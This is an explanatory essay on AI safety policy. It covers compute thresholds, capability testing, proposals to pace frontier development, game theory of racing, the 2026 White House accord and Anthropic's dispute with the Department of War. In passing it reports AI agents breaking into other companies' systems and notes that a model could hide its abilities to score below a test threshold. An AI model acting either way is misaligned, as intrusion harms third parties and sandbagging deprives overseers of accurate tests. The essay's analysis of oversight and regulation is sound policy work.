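Wider use of AI can also improve protection. Defenders who use AI to fix software flaws need a model that works on their code without attacking anyone else's. A safety method that lets more defenders use such a model may prevent more harm than it causes, even if it also makes AI more profitable.

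A negative safety tax would show that a safety method also improves capability. Comparing sales with and without the method would also be useful, because a method can make a product more popular without making it more capable.

Risk compensation could lead developers to respond to a new safety method by releasing a system earlier, letting more people use it, or giving it more permissions. A company that deploys anything below a fixed risk limit will tend to turn each safety gain into more capability until it reaches the limit again. If it lowers the limit as its methods improve, the public keeps some of the gain.

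The useful evidence on the climber argument is how often serious failures happen and how much damage each one does. If the number of failures halves every year but the average damage triples, total harm grows by half each year. Records of past failures can reveal such a trend for common accidents, but a few years without a disaster are poor evidence about the risk of one that happens once a century.

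## Policies that limit power and policies that require safeguards

A rule can stop a company from turning every safety gain into more capability. Some rules limit how powerful AI systems become, while others let them become more powerful but require safeguards to keep up. Both kinds are called AI regulation, so this table sorts the main policies by what they change.

| Policy | What it changes | Effect on harmful uses | Effect on protective uses |
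|---|---|---|---|
| Training limits and pauses | Capability | Delays new dangerous skills | Delays new protective skills |
| Export controls on AI chips | Capability in the target countries | Slows attackers there | Slows defenders there too |
| Tests, audits and safety cases | Disposition and safeguards | Can reveal faults before they do harm | Mostly costs time |
| Vetting of users | Access | Keeps out people who fail the check | Also keeps out some honest people |
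| Secure storage of models | Access | Makes it harder to steal the model | Very little |
| Money for patches and disease defence | Hardening | Makes attacks less likely to succeed | Gives defenders more resources |

A pause leaves attackers and defenders with the models they already have. This helps defenders who have good tools but are behind on their work, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software. But it hurts when protection depends on a tool nobody has built yet, such as a model that could design a vaccine for an unfamiliar virus.

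Export controls work because, as Carlsmith points out, advanced AI needs many chips from a very specific supply chain. They slow a hospital's security staff as much as a military hacking unit in the same country.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a certain use. Carlsmith thinks companies whose mistakes could kill everyone should have to make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He would make it illegal to go ahead until a neutral third party had certified that the system met clear standards. Writing a safety case doesn't weaken a model, but a regulator limits capability whenever it refuses approval, so the same law can stop a careless company while requiring only paperwork from a careful one.

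The other access policies depend on secure storage. A trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its filters or identity checks.

Hardening asks nothing of AI developers, so it also protects against stolen models and models from countries with no AI laws.

### Counting computing power

Most AI laws need a line between the models they cover and the ones they leave alone. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if training it took more than 10^25 operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A common estimate of the total is:

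operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 operations. The models that O'Brien and colleagues used to test data filtering took about 2.3 × 10^22, less than a four-hundredth as many.

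A developer may legally build a model above the threshold, however powerful, but must test it, reduce the serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the same category, and a developer can argue that a model above it doesn't belong there.

Lawmakers like this kind of threshold because developers can estimate the figure before training starts and large training runs are hard to hide. A run of 10^26 operations, for example, would occupy 25,000 AI chips for nearly four months if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

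The number of operations used in training is a much poorer guide to what the finished model can do. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing power they took. Anthropic clarified that its count of operations includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

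California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. By that definition, some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 would not count as frontier models. It is unclear from Kaplan's statement how many of them are also below the EU's lower line.

### Why the same computing power buys different abilities

Better training methods get more ability out of each operation. Kaplan writes that such improvements account for most of the recent growth in capability. If training becomes three times as efficient every year (an invented rate), a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. That is below even the EU's line, although the model will be just as dangerous. A fixed threshold therefore covers fewer and fewer of the models lawmakers meant it to cover.

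Inefficient training causes the opposite error. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

The total also doesn't show what a model learned, and a model that designs viruses may need more care than a much larger one that writes advertisements. The largest version of Evo 2, the biology model, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9 trillion DNA letters. That comes to about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the EU's threshold.

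In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a measure closer to ability, *pretraining loss*, which is how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. A lower loss is better. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Kaplan welcomed the idea but doubts that loss is a good basis for a limit, because loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, reports some of his figures, with ability measured on a combined index.

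| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models and still scores 12 points below o3. Companies can also change the measured loss by adjusting how they train or test a model. Kaplan worries most that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

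Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Policymakers could therefore sensibly use a compute threshold to decide which developers have to test their models, then use the test results to decide which safeguards each model needs.

### Testing what a model can do

Many companies already use thresholds based on ability in their own safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers name certain abilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. Developers consider the risk from such an ability intolerable *without sufficient safeguards*. A developer whose model crosses the threshold can therefore add filters, vet users and guard the model better instead of weakening it.

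In one kind of test, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. Suppose 10 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 25 of another 100 succeed with it. The measured increase is 15 percentage points, but with groups this small the true increase could easily be anywhere from 5 to 25. If the threshold is 20 points, the test can't show whether the model exceeds it. A larger trial would give a clearer answer but take longer, and a model that hides its ability could still score below the threshold.

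*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that no existing scale of ability works like a thermometer, where one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Going from 60 to 70 on a benchmark may be a bigger or smaller improvement than going from 70 to 80. This is a serious problem for a law that requires companies to halve the speed of progress. It matters less for a threshold based on whether novices can complete a particular task, because nobody has to know how far past the threshold a model is.

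Tests also have to happen early enough, because a test just before release comes too late if somebody has already stolen the model or the company has been using it internally for months. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. A rule that applies only to releases would not cover any of the three.

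### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of Pachocki and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI would speed up AI research while competition kept any single company from slowing down.

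The signatories asked for preparations that would make it possible to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses this in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, where he endorses the request but wants to go somewhat further. Carlsmith calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes". People who disagree about whether to slow down can still agree to prepare, because preparing keeps the choice open.

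After the break-ins, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies might have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of capability so that work on preventing harm can keep up, though he expects progress to still seem fast. In November, he outlined a law with five parts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, outside tests and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limits, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could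 help build the next one. The government could also block risky training.

Most parts of this plan require safeguards, and only the last two limit capability directly. Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't.

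The worry about authoritarian states is a strong objection to a pause by democracies alone, but a much weaker one to a pause that every country joins and can verify. AI's benefits are a reason to keep any pause short. The main disagreement with people who want a full halt is whether anyone can build AI safely now. MIRI, which calls for a worldwide halt, thinks that nobody knows how to do so and that a failure could leave no survivors to try again. If MIRI is right, waiting 90 days between models would mostly postpone the disaster.

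David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. Rules can do that by burdening small companies more than large ones. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 40 per cent for one that takes in $50 million. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. California's law applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to examine his plan closely, but it isn't evidence of whether the plan would make anyone safer.

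Dave Karpf (2026) is just as suspicious of Amodei but wants the industry to have less control over itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and observes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. On this view, it would be better for a legislature to write the law than for the leading company to draft it.

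### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that restraint and technical safety work depend on each other. In his view, good research won't save anyone if researchers don't have enough time to make each generation of AI safe before the next arrives. He says people who reject restraint but admit this could realistically happen are in effect saying "our plan is to die" if it does.

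He also disagrees with campaigners who want the safety community to largely give up on technical work and promote restraint instead. A pause is useful mainly for what people do with the time, and a ban on nearly all AI development could stop the research the pause was meant to allow.

Carlsmith lists several ways restraint could backfire. An international body strong enough to enforce it might concentrate power dangerously. Democracies might fall behind authoritarian states. A badly run pause might provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Progress might build up during the pause and then reach an unprepared society all at once. He still thinks people should try hard to make it possible to slow down when safety requires it, and he thinks even limited or temporary success would be valuable. He is most optimistic about rules within one country, where a government already exists to enforce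 them.

Carlsmith gives an example in which a country does better by racing to build superintelligence only if its rival races too. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if the country builds it first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Many people instead assume that countries face a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does.

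To turn these chances into scores, suppose your country values a future that it leads at 100, a shared future at 70, a future that the rival leads at 40, and extinction at zero. (These values are invented, and when both countries rush, each has an even chance of being first.)

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 63 | 16 |
| You rush | 50 | 33 |

Holding back is better for you if the rival also holds back, by 63 to 50, but rushing is better if the rival rushes. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if you are at least 57 per cent sure that the rival will too, so inspections that make each side more confident that the other is holding back could be enough to prevent a race.

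The result depends on the values assumed. If your country values a shared future at only 50, holding back together scores 45, and rushing is always better for you. This is a real prisoner's dilemma, because each country scores only 33 if both rush. A government that puts the chance of extinction from its own system at 5 per cent would also rush, because it would expect to score 95 if its rival held back. Convincing evidence of the danger could therefore help an agreement as much as inspections could.

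### Delays and permanent limits

A delay ends when a condition is met or a set time has passed. Pachocki's limits end when a company's monitoring is good enough, and Amodei's proposed wait ends after a set number of days. A permanent limit rules out whatever stronger systems could have done, including the protection they might have provided.

A delay with a fixed end date is easy to enforce, but it ends whether or not anyone has used the time. At the rate they managed between May and November 2026, open-source maintainers would take 75 days to patch about 250 of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them, or about 6 per cent of those still unpatched. The same 75 days would be ample for companies to install existing Windows updates. A useful delay has to be long enough for the slowest necessary job, or come with money to speed that job up.

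Making a delay conditional ties its length to the work required, but the delay becomes permanent if nobody can meet the condition. Someone also has to judge whether a company has met it, and a company that judges its own monitoring has an obvious reason to pass itself.

A permanent cap on computing power may also limit AI only temporarily, because more efficient training allows more capable models under the same cap every year. In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN worries about this for agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips, since smaller, unmonitored groups could soon be enough to train a dangerous model. One commenter replies with a guess that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods could reproduce it with 10^26, which is still a lot of computation to hide. Another concludes that secret projects are easier than planners thought, so a pause can't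 last as long. Both replies rest on guesses, but training a given model clearly takes less computation over time.

Developers could also slow down without taking anything away from present users. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving chips from research on stronger models to other work, such as serving customers. In their example, pacing cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's computing power. If progress depended only on computing power, a year of research would then yield less than four months' progress at the old pace. A hospital could keep using today's models to repair its software, and might find them easier to get.

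The main difficulty is checking that companies comply. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method, in which companies log what each chip is doing, isn't reliable enough against a company that wants to cheat. They think additional checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent. Regulators would also have to decide which research counts, since work on making a model more reliable can also make it more capable.

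### What the White House accord requires

The main US agreement of 2026 asks companies for safeguards, not a slowdown. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should check them independently, and a board committee should oversee all of this and make sure problems get fixed.

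The accord does not require a weaker model. A company can comply with it and still release the most capable system ever built, as long as its controls work.

The accord set no dates at first. On 3 December, the White House announced the deadlines the companies had agreed to. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| By | What each company has agreed to do |
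|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is keeping the accord |

The auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The accord's commitments are voluntary and create no new legal duties, although Trump called the accord morally binding. A company that hired an auditor and then ignored its findings would break its promise without breaking the law.

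The government's earlier scheme for testing models is voluntary too. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that companies can submit advanced models for government tests up to 30 days before release, and that the threshold for which models qualify is classified. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a company has left out a model that meets the threshold. When Trump signed the order behind this scheme in June, the head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called it an important step but said "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

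Audits can be valuable if auditors have access to the information they need. Anthropic now has outside evaluators working inside the company. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to let such evaluators see the same information as the company's own risk teams and report incidents. They could check, for example, how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee the company's AI agents. Even then, someone must be able and willing to act on any serious fault an auditor finds.

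### When the developer's control is the risk

Most of these policies assume that the developer should be able to correct, restrict or switch off its model, but the US Department of War (the Pentagon) treated that ability as a danger.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed. On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses within three days. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

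In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the department by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. It accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a risk in itself.

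The department has some reason to worry, because an army that relies on a model during a battle would be in serious trouble if the supplier changed how it behaved or switched it off. Civilian users faced a similar problem in June, when Anthropic switched off two models for everyone to comply with a government order. But the ability to change a model or switch it off also lets a developer repair a dangerous fault or cut off a user who is planning an attack. If the developer gives up that ability, the public has to trust the customer instead.

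Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. In its petition, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes, the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. It also says that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the ruling for creating uncertainty for other contractors. (CCIA is a trade association for technology companies.)

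In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that a separate designation under a different law was unlawful. As of 20 November, the Washington court had not decided whether to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

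If the ruling stands, it could discourage safeguards that a developer controls, because a supplier that keeps the power to enforce its own limits may lose government contracts to one that doesn't. A contract could ease the conflict by guaranteeing the customer a fixed version of the model and requiring both parties to approve any change. Neither could then alter the model secretly, but urgent repairs would also have to wait for both to approve.

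### What to ask about a proposal

A policymaker who wants to know whether a proposal will make people safer, and at what cost, can ask the following questions.

- Which harm would it prevent, and by what route? A limit on training does nothing about an attack that criminals can already carry out with a public model.
- Who would lose protective ability, and can they get it another way? A large bank can apply for vetted access, but a volunteer who maintains a small program may not have the time.
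- What puts a system under the rule, and what happens then? The consequence could be a test, a set of safeguards, a delay or a ban, and the name of the law won't always reveal which.
- How could a company get round the threshold, and who will update it? A line that made sense in 2024 may miss dangerous models by 2027.
- If it imposes a delay, what work will people do in that time, who will pay for it, and what ends the delay?
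- Who checks compliance, what can they see, and can they stop anything?
- Who gains control over the system, and who becomes dependent on them? Lawmakers should also ask what happens if that party is careless, goes bankrupt or comes under new leadership.
- What will rivals and other countries do in response? If the answer depends on trust, the proposal needs a way for each side to check the other.
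- What result would show that the policy had failed? For a fund that pays for software repairs, it might be that people still take as long to install them two years later.
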